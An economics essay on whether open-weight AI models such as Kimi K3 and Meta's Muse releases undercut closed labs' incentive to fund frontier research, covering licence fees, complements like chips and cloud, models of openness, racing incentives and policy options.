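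The calculation assumes that labs spend the same fraction of their expected margin on research, which they don't. Anthropic and OpenAI have been spending investors' money, and other influences on research were changing at the same time. Rijo quotes the amended filing's warning that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its own definition of a dramatic AI-driven acceleration in progress. If AI makes each research dollar more productive, labs have a reason to spend more even if each model earns less. Mowshowitz read the filing as saying that Anthropic would lose to rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI. A lab that believes this may keep increasing its research even when current margins are disappointing.

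Open models could also have increased research spending. K3 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to develop better models, because customers could now find comparable ones elsewhere. Aghion and colleagues describe this as the escape-competition effect. If it outweighed the disincentive from lower expected margins, labs would have spent less without K3. The rise in total spending is consistent with either effect being stronger.

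A year and a half after R1's release, investors had put well over $100 billion of new money into frontier labs, and Anthropic was signing contracts for computing years in advance. This rules out the most extreme version of the premise, Chizhik's claim that the incentive to fund the next training run was evaporating. Open releases may still have made research less attractive than it would otherwise have been.

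### A comparison that could test it

A better test would use a difference-in-differences design to compare research on products that face strong open-weight rivals with research on products that don't. Both kinds of product benefit from general enthusiasm about AI, so the difference between them could help separate the effect of open models from other influences.

Coding would be a natural choice for the exposed product, and cyber security might serve as the comparison because open-weight models lag further behind there. Suppose a lab's spending on coding research rises by 30 percent, from $1 billion in the six months before K3 to $1.3 billion in the six months after, while its spending on cyber security research rises by 50 percent, from $400 million to $600 million. If coding research would also have grown by 50 percent without K3, it would have reached $1.5 billion. The estimated effect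 of K3 is therefore a $200 million reduction in coding research, even though the lab's spending on it rose.

That estimate would be wrong if coding research had been going to grow more slowly even without K3, for instance because coding was the older product. Researchers could check whether the two budgets had grown at similar rates before K3. A harder problem is that the lab might respond to K3 by moving money into research where it has less competition. If $50 million of the cyber security budget came from coding for this reason, cyber security research would otherwise have grown by 37.5 percent, to $550 million. At that rate, coding would have reached $1.375 billion. In that case, K3 reduced coding research by $75 million but total research by only $25 million, because the other $50 million went to cyber security.

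Labs would also have to divide their spending by product, which they may be unable to do because much of it goes into a base model that supports every product. Outsiders could instead count the researchers a lab hires for each kind of work, or track how often it releases specialized models. Zhang and colleagues' measurements for separate uses range from a rapid loss of share in programming to no loss in translation. These would help show where competition is strongest, but a model's share of tokens doesn't measure research spending, and labs may spend very little specifically on translation.

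This comparison would still combine the effect of publishing K3 with the effect of having one more strong competitor. To separate them, researchers would need to compare open releases with closed releases of similar quality and price. Alibaba stopped publishing its leading models earlier in 2026 and reversed that decision in July, which offers a possible starting point. If closed labs responded in the same way whether or not Alibaba published the weights, publication itself would matter less than the argument assumes. One company's change of policy is too little evidence on its own, especially since Alibaba may have been responding to its rivals.

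### Research after Meta opened LLaMA

There is some evidence that an open release increases research by others. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) studies what happened after Meta opened LLaMA, an advanced language model, in 2023. Habibi, an economist, started with a public catalog of more than 108,000 AI papers from 2019 onward that had official code on GitHub. He used the papers' titles and abstracts to identify work on language models, and GitHub's records to see who owned and contributed to each project, so he could follow individual researchers before and after the release.

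Habibi measured research-related activity using these publication and code records. He found a significant increase among researchers who worked on language models. He describes the study as the first to give evidence on whether open-source software stimulates research activity.

The increase was in publicly shared research. The data include only people who had taken part in a project with open code, so the study can't show whether a closed lab canceled a private experiment because a free model was coming. It also doesn't measure spending, so a university group that starts ten small projects with LLaMA adds more to these records than a company that spends $1 billion on one secret training run.

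The timing is another reason for caution, because LLaMA came out soon after ChatGPT had drawn enormous attention to language models, and researchers in the field might have become more active even without LLaMA. Still, the result resembles the findings on engineered mice and Celera's genes, where easier access also led to more follow-on work. It makes Mowshowitz's point about people building on each other's models more plausible, but does not show what happens to the companies whose sales suffer.

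Habibi also built a theoretical model of those companies. In it, a firm looks at the best open language model available and decides whether to develop a better one. It can then open its new model, which lets outsiders improve it, or keep it closed for a while and sell access. A firm counts as large if it owns many of the products that language models can improve. Both small and large firms may find it profitable to develop their own model when the existing open one is only modest, but only large firms are likely to when it is very good.

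If Habibi's prediction is right, strong open models would reduce research mainly by discouraging smaller companies from training their own models. That loss would not show up in the budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic. It would not show up as a budget cut at the smaller companies either, because a startup that uses Kimi K3 instead of training a competing model never sets up a frontier research budget.

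## How companies that give models away pay for research

In Habibi's model, a firm can profit from publishing a language model if it owns many products that the technology improves. That conflicts with the argument's first premise, that a lab recovers its research spending from the margin on the finished model. Companies that publish weights have other ways to pay for research, but most of these methods work only for certain companies or up to a certain scale.

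### Complements

Nvidia's chips are a complement to AI models, meaning a product that sells better when models are cheap, since anyone who runs an open-weight model needs chips. A May 2026 memo in the newsletter A Letter a Day puts Nvidia's investment in open-weight research at $26 billion. It explains the spending as a defense of Nvidia's main business, because the more profit closed labs keep, the less money customers have left to spend on computing.

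That explanation leaves out closed labs' spending on computing. Almost all of Anthropic's roughly $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases is for computing and infrastructure. If open models led closed labs to train less, chipmakers would sell somewhat less to those labs while selling more to companies that host open models.

A company that pays for a free model also bears the whole cost but earns only on its own part of the extra sales. The research pays for itself if

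extra sales of the complement × the company's share of them × its margin rate > research cost

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model costs $3 billion to develop. A chipmaker that gets 80 percent of the extra chip sales and keeps 70 cents of each dollar recovers that cost if the model creates about $5.4 billion of new chip sales. A chipmaker that gets 10 percent and keeps 50 cents of each dollar needs $60 billion. This is why complements such as chips are a better source of research money when one company dominates the market for them.

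Open models complement Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon published the weights of Ergo in December 2026, and it rents out the chips that customers need to run such models. It also has a reason to want an alternative to the closed models it resells, because it doesn't have to share the margin on its own models with an outside developer. When it sells Claude, it reportedly receives around half of Anthropic's gross margin.

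Meta has no cloud business and earns its main income from advertising. When it released the first LLaMA models in 2023, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not expect them to bring in much revenue soon and planned to build generative AI into every Meta product. In 2024 he said that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research," as quoted by Fortune (2025), but that it would for closed providers. He therefore accepted the first premise for companies that sell access to models, but not for Meta. His argument addresses the concern that a company harms itself by releasing a model, but not the concern that rivals lose sales to a free one.

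Advertising can pay for a lot of research, but Meta's managers decide each year whether open models are a good use of the money, and they have changed their minds several times.

### A weaker model for free and a stronger one for sale

By mid-2025 Zuckerberg was warning that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In April 2026 the company kept its new model, Muse Spark, closed. Fortune (2026) noted that outside developers could use it only through a private preview for selected partners, which made it less accessible than rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

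Meta returned to open weights on August 10 with Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

On October 12, Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model at the time, and kept the weights private. Three days later, it published the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes this model as a tool for coding and agent work that can run on Apple desktop computers. Meta acknowledged that the open model was less capable than Muse Wonder, according to the technology news site AiSeek (2026).

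A company that gives away one model and sells a better one hopes that the free model will attract developers and that those with harder problems will pay for the better one. The risk is that the free model will be good enough for them too. The better it is, the less the company can charge for the paid model. Suppose the paid model, Muse Wonder, does work worth $100,000 a month to a customer, the free model does work worth $70,000, and a host charges $20,000 to run the free model. The customer comes out $50,000 ahead with the free model, so it will pay at most $50,000 for Muse Wonder. If the free model's work were worth only $40,000, the customer would pay up to $80,000.

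Patience doubted that Meta would sell much of Muse Wonder anyway. Meta had no enterprise sales force, and he expected the open release to satisfy many of the buyers it needed. He wrote that in October Meta was making no money directly from either model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out computing, were better placed to profit from the free one. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that customers could get the weights through their cloud services.

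The release may have cost Meta fewer sales than the example implies, because customers could already download Kimi K3. OpenAI and Google follow a similar policy with gpt-oss and Gemma. This policy fits the first premise for a company like OpenAI, which earns its money mainly from closed models. The margin on those models pays for the research, and the free model is closer to marketing.

### License fees from hosts

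Moonshot has no advertising business or large cloud business, so it has tried to collect money from the companies that sell its models. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the permissive MIT license with one added condition. According to Willison, any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. The license did not require companies that hosted the model to pay Moonshot.

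The Kimi K3 License, which came with the weights in July 2026, keeps the display rule and adds a second condition for "Model as a Service," defined as giving outsiders access to the model and control over its inputs, settings or training data. A company in that business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million in any 12 months.

The threshold is much lower than it first appears because it applies to annual revenue, not monthly revenue as in the display rule. It also counts everything the company and its affiliates earn from any product, so a large cloud company would exceed it without any revenue from K3. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China, called the threshold "comically low" and concluded that nearly every cloud platform would have to negotiate.

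Several kinds of user still pay nothing. A bank of any size can run K3 for its own staff because internal use is exempt. The license also exempts products that use the model only inside particular features, so a coding company like Cursor could build its next product on K3 without the agreement a host needs. If the product were large enough, it would have to display the Kimi name, unless the company used the model through a host that Moonshot has certified.

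According to a Reuters report cited by Exploring ChatGPT, Moonshot has asked for up to 30 percent of revenue in some agreements. The Chinese IT company Chinasoft International has disclosed a revenue-sharing deal.

A fee like this raises the price that competition produces. A host that spends $1.00 on serving and owes 30 percent of its revenue must charge at least $1.43 to break even, since it keeps only $1.00 of that. If Moonshot has the same serving cost and charges the same price, it earns 43 cents whether it or the host makes the sale. Competition still pushes what the hosts keep toward serving cost, as in the third premise, but the developer earns a margin.

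That margin can pay for frontier research only if hosts sell enough. The lab in the worked example spends $3 billion and earns $100 million a month once equivalent models are on sale, so it falls $1.8 billion short over 12 months. License fees would have to bring in another $150 million a month to close the gap. If the lab receives 30 percent of hosts' sales, hosts would need to sell $500 million of the model every month, about 9 percent of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

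Moonshot may also struggle to charge the full 30 percent. If the fee is too high, a host can promote another open-weight model instead, and large customers can still run K3 themselves. Some hosts add their own protections. Databricks, for example, forbids customers from using the Kimi models it sells to build a competing model, a restriction missing from the license on the downloadable weights.

Other Chinese developers have had the same trouble with hosts. BestHub, a technology site, reports that the cloud services Volcano Engine, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud began selling cheap coding subscriptions based on open models, which undercut the developers' own paid services. MiniMax then tightened its license. Programmers can still run its model for their own coding, and the model remains free for academic and nonprofit research.

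These licenses weaken the second premise, because a host that owes the developer a third of its revenue is paying part of the research cost. They also make the models less open. A developer that recovers its research costs this way is doing what the first premise describes, with hosts selling on its behalf.

### Reputation and feedback

A company that is behind has less to lose by publishing and may gain attention it couldn't buy. When Meta was deciding what to do with Llama 2 in 2023, many people thought it lagged far behind its rivals. Two of its research leaders, Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau, argued for a wide release. According to Fortune (2024), they believed openness would improve the model faster and at lower cost. Others at the company worried seriously about charging for the product later, once customers were used to getting it for free.

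Meta also expected to learn from outside developers, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023) that "by seeing how these tools are used by others, our own teams can learn." Meta can learn from the problems developers report and the adapted versions they publish. But when customers run the model on somebody else's servers, the record of what they asked and how well the model answered stays on those servers.

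*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) tries to estimate how much this feedback is worth to a developer, using data on models from Hugging Face combined with the models' documentation. In the paper's economic model, developers first choose how open to be, and outside programmers then choose which model to build on. The programmers' work doesn't improve the current model, but the developer uses what it learns from them to improve the next one, which attracts more programmers.

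Preliminary estimates suggest that the immediate benefits of opening a model cover less than half of the immediate cost, so a developer that opens its model must expect to recover the rest later.

Jamison and Yu inferred that later benefit, though. They assumed that companies choose their level of openness sensibly, set the costs to match the observed choices, and attributed the remainder to future gains. If Meta opened Llama partly to help its advertising business, or Moonshot published out of conviction, their calculation could include those motives in expected feedback. The estimates are good evidence that short-term sales don't explain open releases, but weaker evidence that feedback does.

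Reputation is even harder to value. Far more people knew of Moonshot after K3 than before, but some of that recognition came from the model's quality and would have followed a closed release too.

### When a leader gains from openness

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the choice facing a leader that expects a competitor. The leader sells a model to a customer, who adapts it into an application. In a second period, a rival offers its own model at a low fee, and the customer decides whether to switch.

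At the start, the leader chooses a high or low fee, w, and a level of openness, η. Openness covers everything the leader provides that makes its model easier to adapt, such as weights, documentation, tools and legal permissions. More openness leads the customer to use the model more, but some of the published material also makes the rival's model easier to adapt later. For example, a customer that has set up its data and tests with the leader's public tools can reuse part of that work when it switches to the rival.

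Using the leader's model also gives the customer experience that is worthless with any other model. Its staff learn how the model fails and which instructions work. Let k be the strength of this effect and Q the amount of use in the first period. If both developers charge the low fee in the second period, the customer stays with the leader when

k × Q ≥ η

The left side is the advantage of experience with the leader's model, and the right side is the help that the leader's openness gives to the rival. First-period use is

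Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c

where θ is the customer's revenue per unit of use and c measures how expensive adaptation is. More openness therefore raises both sides of the condition, while a lower fee raises only the left side.

The table uses numbers from one of the paper's illustrations, in which θ is 5, c is 1, the fee is 2.5 or 0.5, and openness can range from 0 to 1.5. The leader's best choices and earnings follow from the formulas.

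| Strength of experience (k) | Fee at the start | Openness | Use in first period | Customer's choice | Leader's total earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Switches | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Stays | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | Stays | 9.0 |

When experience matters little, keeping the customer would require the leader to give up too much revenue now, so it opens the model fully and charges the high fee until the customer leaves. Once k passes about 0.19, keeping the customer is worth more, so the leader restricts what it publishes. Above about 0.24, the leader does better with a low fee. The customer then uses the model so much that its experience outweighs the help to the rival, even though the leader has published nearly everything.

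A leader therefore opens its model when it expects to lose the customer anyway or when it is confident of keeping the customer. It has the most reason to be secretive when its chance of keeping the customer is between these extremes. A rule that forced it to open fully would not change its earnings in the first row but would reduce them by 13 percent in the last row, from 9.0 to 7.8.

Xu and colleagues give the example of Alibaba, which publishes its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud. They cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 adapted versions of Qwen that programmers had published by August 2026. The count is consistent with the idea that programmers build up experience with one family of models, but it doesn't measure how many of them pay Alibaba.

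In the analysis, the customer's experience makes the customer's later work cheaper but doesn't improve the leader's next model, and neither developer decides how much to spend on research. Both omissions matter for research funding. The analysis also assumes that the leader sets the price of its service without competition from hosts selling the same weights. With that competition, the leader would earn less in every row where it publishes enough for hosts to run the model. The results are most useful for understanding why a company changes its policy as its position changes, as Meta and Alibaba did.

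### Public money

Governments and public institutions can pay for models without expecting sales. The Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers did not need to make a profit, so it could release the data and code as well as the weights. Public or charitable funding also suits models that no company would find profitable. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. These projects are far smaller than a frontier lab's research program.

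China may be supporting work closer to the frontier. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that outsiders probably can't determine how much Chinese labs cover their own costs and how much they depend on various kinds of state subsidy. Artzi thinks an industrial policy is likely but calls any conclusion about it partly speculation.

If Moonshot receives large subsidies, the first premise doesn't apply to it, and low margins on K3 would not stop it from developing a successor. The subsidies would also increase the harm to unsubsidized rivals, which would be competing with a company that never has to recover its costs.

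### The free-rider objection

Critics of open release also doubt that it is financially sustainable. A commentary summarized by Caixin Global, a Chinese business news service, argues that no rational newcomer will spend billions on a model when it can download one. The commentary calls the business model of China's open-weight startups deeply flawed because the startups lose large amounts of money, their free models subsidize direct competitors, and investors are growing impatient.

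The objection is strongest against a company whose only product is the model. Habibi's model makes a similar prediction about small firms. The objection is weaker against Nvidia or Amazon, which can profit from a free model even if everyone else uses it too. But each would prefer somebody else to pay for it. If a free model would raise the profits of three cloud companies by $2 billion each but costs $3 billion to develop, none will build it alone, even though their combined profits would rise by $6 billion before the development cost.

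Companies that rely on downloaded models may also only be postponing spending on their own. Cursor first built products on Moonshot's free weights and is now training its own base model, which revenue from those products can help pay for.

Open developers may also be free riding themselves. Artzi writes that if the accusations of distillation are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp." Hosts would then depend on Moonshot's research, which would in turn depend on Anthropic's. If open competition reduced research at the closed labs, open developers would have less to learn from, and their progress would slow too.

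Some recent events suggest that companies that give models away are under pressure. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* reported that Moonshot suspended new K3 subscriptions because demand strained its computing capacity within 48 hours. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so other companies could not host K3 to meet the excess demand.

Publication looks more sensible during this shortage, because a lab without enough chips loses few sales when other hosts serve customers it would have turned away. Under the K3 license, it can also collect a share of the hosts' revenue. Publishing would lose the lab much more once it had enough computing to serve everyone, so Moonshot's policy may depend on a temporary shortage.

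Unlike Moonshot, Alibaba has a large cloud business to complement its models, yet it withheld the weights of its leading models for part of 2026. It reversed course on July 19, three days after Moonshot unveiled K3, by previewing Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. The investor Tomasz Tunguz listed Qwen 3.8 among the open releases expected over the next few weeks. Alibaba's reasons are not public. It may have withheld the weights because its cloud income did not make up for the sales that other hosts took, and changed its mind because keeping them private was losing it more than it gained once developers could turn to Moonshot. Its changes of policy show that even a company with a large cloud business doesn't always find openness worthwhile.

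The commentary predicts that Chinese developers will keep raising commercial barriers, as Moonshot did with its license. It suggests charging overseas cloud companies and exempting Chinese ones, so that foreign customers would pay for research and domestic businesses would get cheap AI. Moonshot's license does not make this distinction, and Chinasoft's deal indicates that Moonshot also charges Chinese companies.

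### The July 2026 letter

Eight days after K3 appeared, many companies that benefit from open models urged American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task, and let customers keep control of their data and change suppliers. They acknowledged that nobody can recall weights after release, but thought that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'.

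Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, and Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Caixin Global reports 273 signatories.

| Some of the signatories | How cheap open models help their business |
| --- | --- |
| Nvidia, AMD, Intel | More customers need chips |
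| Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave | More customers rent computing |
| Together AI, Fireworks AI, Makora | They can sell models they did not develop |
| DoorDash, Uber, Spotify | They pay less for AI in their own products |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | The startups they fund have lower costs |
| Meta, Mistral | They remain free to publish their own models |

Most of these companies gain from open models no matter who pays to develop them. Their signatures are good evidence that complements are valuable, but signing a letter costs nothing, and only some of the companies spend substantial amounts on research that they publish. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by its immediate interests, particularly since Ball, one of its executives, had argued a week earlier that open-weight models deter investment.

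The letter barely discusses how developers will recover the cost of a frontier model. According to the commentary summarized by Caixin Global, the coalition admitted that open weights may erode model makers' profits, but the letter doesn't mention those profits. Its main funding proposals are that policymakers give startups and researchers more access to computing and invest in shared datasets, tools and tests. The signatories also defended distillation as a normal technique but accepted that unlawful copying from closed models is a legitimate concern.

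### Who chooses the research

Andreas Kirsch, a machine learning researcher, objected that paying for research through complements would let the companies that sell computing decide which research to fund.

Companies that give models away to sell chips or cloud computing share only some of their users' interests. A chipmaker gains from models that run best on its own chips and from uses that require a lot of computing. It has less reason to pay for a method that halves the computing needed for each task, unless customers then do more than twice as many tasks. A lab that sells answers keeps the savings from such a method for as long as it can maintain its price. Cloud companies might similarly prefer models too large for a customer's own machines. Meta, which doesn't rent out computing, promoted Muse Spark Open partly on its ability to run on desktop computers.

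The economist Christian Catalini, a research scientist at MIT, agrees that open weights change what companies fund but denies that they reduce total funding. His essay *Some Simple Economics of Open versus Closed AI* appeared in August 2026 on the news site of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that signed the July letter and invests in startups that use AI models. Catalini was once head economist of Meta's financial technology division.

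Catalini set out the reasoning again that month in a guest article for the newsletter Forward Future. He argued that AI models are hard to protect and easy to learn from, so their inventors can't keep most of the value. It goes to whoever owns the scarce things that customers need to use AI on a large scale, which at present are chips and data centers. He expects new suppliers to enter those markets eventually, and private data and established customer relationships to become more important. As models get cheaper, companies with such assets have more reason to pay for improvements, often by training open models on their own information. Open weights would then affect only the direction of investment, meaning "what gets built, who builds it, and who appropriates the returns."

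Catalini supports this with historical examples. Steam engines, electricity and railroads enriched the businesses that used them more than the companies that built them. He cites estimates that American railroads in 1890 earned their owners 3.5 percent a year while returning 48 percent to society as a whole.

The railroads fit poorly with the claim that total investment holds up. By his own account, more than 100 railroad companies went into receivership after the panic of 1893, and investors who lose money in such crashes often abandon the technology completely. The tracks remained useful for decades. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a frontier model loses 96 percent of its market share on OpenRouter within a year, so a crash in AI would leave behind data centers and know-how but few models that people would want to use for long.

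Catalini's article also contains no figures on research spending, so it gives a reason to expect other investors to replace the labs' money but doesn't show that they have. Even if they replaced all of it, frontier research could still lose funding. A hospital group that adapts an open model with its own records adds to total investment in AI, but it isn't paying for the next general model. If $10 billion moved from frontier labs to projects like that, total investment would stay the same, as Catalini predicts, and spending on frontier research would fall, as Ball predicts.

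Catalini expects the leading labs to keep earning well from their best models as long as they stay far enough ahead. He thinks they will protect that income by tying customers in with other software, buying or building complements such as chips, and moving into fields where a small lead is worth a lot. In medicine, for example, a lab that discovers a drug slightly before its rivals can patent it and exclude them for years, even if they publish an equally good model the following month.

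## Whether less frontier investment would be a loss, and what governments could do

Even if open models reduce spending on frontier research, society may not be worse off. Ball predicts that open models will slow companies' frontier investment. Lambert accepts this prediction but welcomes the slowdown. Whether it would be a loss depends partly on whether labs currently spend too much or too little, and on whether slower progress would make AI safer.

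### Two errors in private research spending

A lab can spend too much on research because part of its reward comes at other labs' expense. When a slightly better model wins a customer from a rival, the lab earns the whole margin on that customer, but the customer gains only the slight improvement and the rival loses its margin. Economists call this business stealing. A lab can also spend too little, because customers usually get more value from a model than they pay for it, and the lab has no reason to count that extra value when it sets its budget.

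Suppose, for illustration, that a better model would earn a lab an extra $1.2 billion, including $900 million that rivals would otherwise have earned. The lab would be willing to spend up to $1.2 billion to develop it. If customers gain $500 million beyond what they pay, everyone together gains $800 million (1.2 − 0.9 + 0.5), so the lab's limit is $400 million too high. If customers instead gain $1.2 billion, everyone together gains $1.5 billion, and the limit is $300 million too low. In general, a lab overspends when the earnings it takes from rivals (business stealing) exceed what customers gain beyond what they pay (the uncaptured benefit).

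### An estimate for AI models

Zhang and colleagues compared the two errors using their model of demand on OpenRouter. They divided business stealing by uncaptured benefit, so a ratio above 1 means that labs invest too much and a ratio below 1 means that they invest too little. If each lab sets the most profitable price it can, given its rivals' prices, the ratio depends only on market shares:

ratio = (1 − a − s) / (1 − s)

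Here s is the share of buyers who choose a given leading developer, estimated at 0.27 for each of the three, and a is the share who choose the open-weight alternative, estimated at 0.19. The ratio is 0.54 / 0.73, or 0.74, which means that rivals lose 74 cents of profit for each dollar of benefit that buyers keep. An improvement is therefore worth 17 percent more to buyers and labs together than to the lab that makes it, so labs invest too little.

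The ratio is below 1 because, in the theory, the open-weight alternative is sold at serving cost, so when a buyer leaves it for a better closed model, the buyer gains and no seller loses profit. If nobody used the alternative, the ratio would be exactly 1 and the two errors would cancel.

Better open-weight models increase the alternative's share. If it rises from 19 to 39 percent, as in the study's calculation of a narrower gap, each of the three developers has about 20 percent and the ratio falls to 0.51, which means that labs underinvest by more. By the study's formulas, an improvement would then be worth about 34 percent more to buyers and labs together than to the lab that makes it. In the same model, a rival's improvement reduces what a lab gains by improving its own product, unless the lab already has more than 68 percent of the market. Better open models could therefore discourage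 frontier research while increasing what society loses from each dollar not spent on it.

Buyers would benefit directly, though, by an amount that Zhang and colleagues put at between 18 and 49 percent of what they spend on paid models. In a market with $10 billion of annual sales, the narrower gap would therefore be worth $1.8 billion to $4.9 billion a year to buyers. Sellers of paid models would lose about a quarter of their revenue. If their prices stayed the same and they kept 73 cents of each dollar, the median margin in the study, they would lose about $1.8 billion of profit. Buyers would then gain about what sellers lose at the low estimate, and about $3.1 billion more than that at the high estimate.

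The fall in the ratio from 0.74 to 0.51 is a prediction. So far the ratio has risen, from 0.64 to 0.79, because the alternative's share fell after May 2025 while open-weight models were improving. One reason for the fall in share is that this category leaves out paid open-weight models, whose sellers do have profits to lose.

The estimate also assumes that a new model takes customers from all the others in proportion to their shares. If new frontier models mainly took customers from other frontier models, business stealing would be larger. In data on individual applications, Zhang and colleagues found that models similar in ability to the new one lost no more than the rest, though the result was imprecise. The pricing assumption matters less for the conclusion. With other estimates of how buyers respond to price, and margins between 40 and 80 percent, the ratio ranges from 0.15 to 0.89.

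A further assumption is that rivals don't change their plans in response. To check it, the study simulates two labs that decide each month whether to release a better model. When a release costs 0.6 percent of the market's annual revenue, each lab releases four models a year. Two colluding labs would release three each, and a planner who counted buyers' gains as well as the labs' would choose between six and twelve. Competition therefore brings more releases than collusion, but fewer than would be best for labs and buyers together. For some release costs, however, the simulation never settles on a stable pattern.

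The calculation covers only the companies that buy and sell models. Counting what other researchers learn from a lab's work would strengthen the case for more investment, while counting any harm that more capable AI does to third parties would weaken it.

### What economists have said about open models

Thirty economists and other experts, including Claudia Goldin, David Autor and Susan Athey, signed Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*. They argue that open models let new companies enter the market, challenge established ones and build products for customers who can't afford closed models, such as nonprofits. They compare the debate to early worries about strong encryption, whose harms they consider far smaller than the benefits of the open internet. They urge governments and companies to promote open AI rather than restrict it.

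These benefits go mostly to users and to companies that build on models. The statement doesn't discuss how the developer of an expensive model recovers its costs, so someone could agree with all of it and still expect frontier research to shrink. The signatories chose not to adopt a single definition of open source AI. Several signatories, including Bessen, Nagle and Catalini, have studied related questions, but the statement gives no estimates.

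### More time for society

In Interconnects, Lambert welcomes the slowdown because it gives people more time to deal with the problems that new capabilities bring. He also thinks cheap open models keep power from concentrating in a few labs. He wrote that any single company is very likely to have trouble controlling such an important technology safely.

He does not want open models to catch up completely. He considers it very safe for the best models to stay closed for several months before similar weights become public, and calls this gap a "natural buffer." His two aims can conflict, because if only the closed labs slow down, open developers get closer and the buffer shrinks. The buffer would survive if open developers slowed too, which is plausible to the extent that they learn from the leaders.

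A smaller research budget may also reduce safety, because labs fund safety research from the same budget as their other work, and a lab under pressure could cut it first. Some frontier spending duplicates rivals' work, so a cut might delay new capabilities by less than Lambert hopes. Misuse is a separate concern, because users can strip the safeguards from published weights for a few thousand dollars of computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

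### Less room for caution

Others worry that a close follower makes a leader hurry. jessicata (2024), in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guessed that open models do the opposite, if they affect racing at all. The post supposes that a single closed lab can charge each customer the difference between what its model is worth and what the best open model is worth. For n customers over m days, its revenue is

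n × m × (value of closed model − value of open model)

Suppose the lab has a million customers for 300 days. Its current model is worth $3 a day to each of them, and a better one would be worth $5.

| Daily value of the best open model | Revenue from the current model | Revenue from the better model | Gain from upgrading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 throughout | $600 million | $1.2 billion | $600 million |
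| $2 throughout | $300 million | $900 million | $600 million |
| $1 for 100 days, then $4 | $200 million | $600 million | $400 million |

A better open model always reduces the lab's profit, but it reduces the gain from upgrading only if it overtakes the lab's current model. The post assumes that serving costs nothing and that an open model lowers the prices of the lab's current model and its upgrade by the same amount. These assumptions rule out the escape-competition effect, in which the lab protects more of its margin by pulling ahead.

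In the replies, one commenter imagined a lab that cares somewhat about not advancing the frontier too fast. With no open competitor, it can profit from its current model and hold back. When open models get close, it has to push capabilities as far as it can to stay ahead, and if they catch up anyway, it goes bankrupt. In the discussion that followed, commenters pointed out that a closer follower doesn't change the lab's choice if the lab weighs money against caution at a fixed rate. For the argument to work, something else has to make a small lead especially valuable.

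The risk of a loss could discourage a lab from delaying a launch for more safety tests. In the worked example, each exclusive month is worth $300 million. If rivals will catch up on a fixed date, a one-month delay costs the lab $300 million, whether that date is seven months away or ten. That is the lab's entire profit if it has seven exclusive months, but with ten it would make $1.2 billion and could easily afford the delay.

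Close followers put the most pressure on a leader to shorten safety testing when they do their own research. Such a rival keeps working while the leader delays release for testing, so the leader loses part of its lead. A rival that needs to distill the finished model can't start until it is on sale, so the leader loses much less by waiting.

Other commenters gave reasons why companies and governments might race even without a good financial return. Startup founders tend to believe strongly that they will succeed, so poor prospects may take a long time to discourage them, and meanwhile they push to stay ahead. A developer that values the prestige of having the best open model may release a new one early when someone else publishes a strong competitor.

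A government that had given up on catching up might start spending heavily once an open model brought its researchers near the frontier. Lower profits would matter little to it if it expected a large lead in AI to bring military or political power.

None of the participants offered data, but their arguments are useful because they separate how much labs spend from how carefully they work. An open-weight competitor close behind a lab could cause it to develop fewer models and rush each one.

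### Policies and the step each one changes

Governments could try to protect frontier research, spread its benefits, or reduce the risks of open models, and these aims often conflict. The table shows which part of the argument each proposal would change.

| Proposal | What it changes | Likely effect on closed labs' incentive to do research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict Chinese open models | Fewer companies can sell equivalents (second premise) | Increases it, mainly through domestic sales |
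| Charge for every token | Cheap models become relatively more expensive (third premise) | Increases it slightly |
| Charge for tokens, but exempt open models | Closed models become relatively more expensive (third premise) | Reduces it |
| Block distillation | Exclusive periods last longer | Increases it |
| Permit distillation | Exclusive periods get shorter | Reduces it |
| Fund open models publicly | Their developers don't need a margin (first premise) | Reduces it, but adds public research |

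### Restrictions on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. The chairs compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which small carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it.

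*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Companies would also have to meet a standard for where their models come from, and a "bill of materials" would list the AI components in a product.

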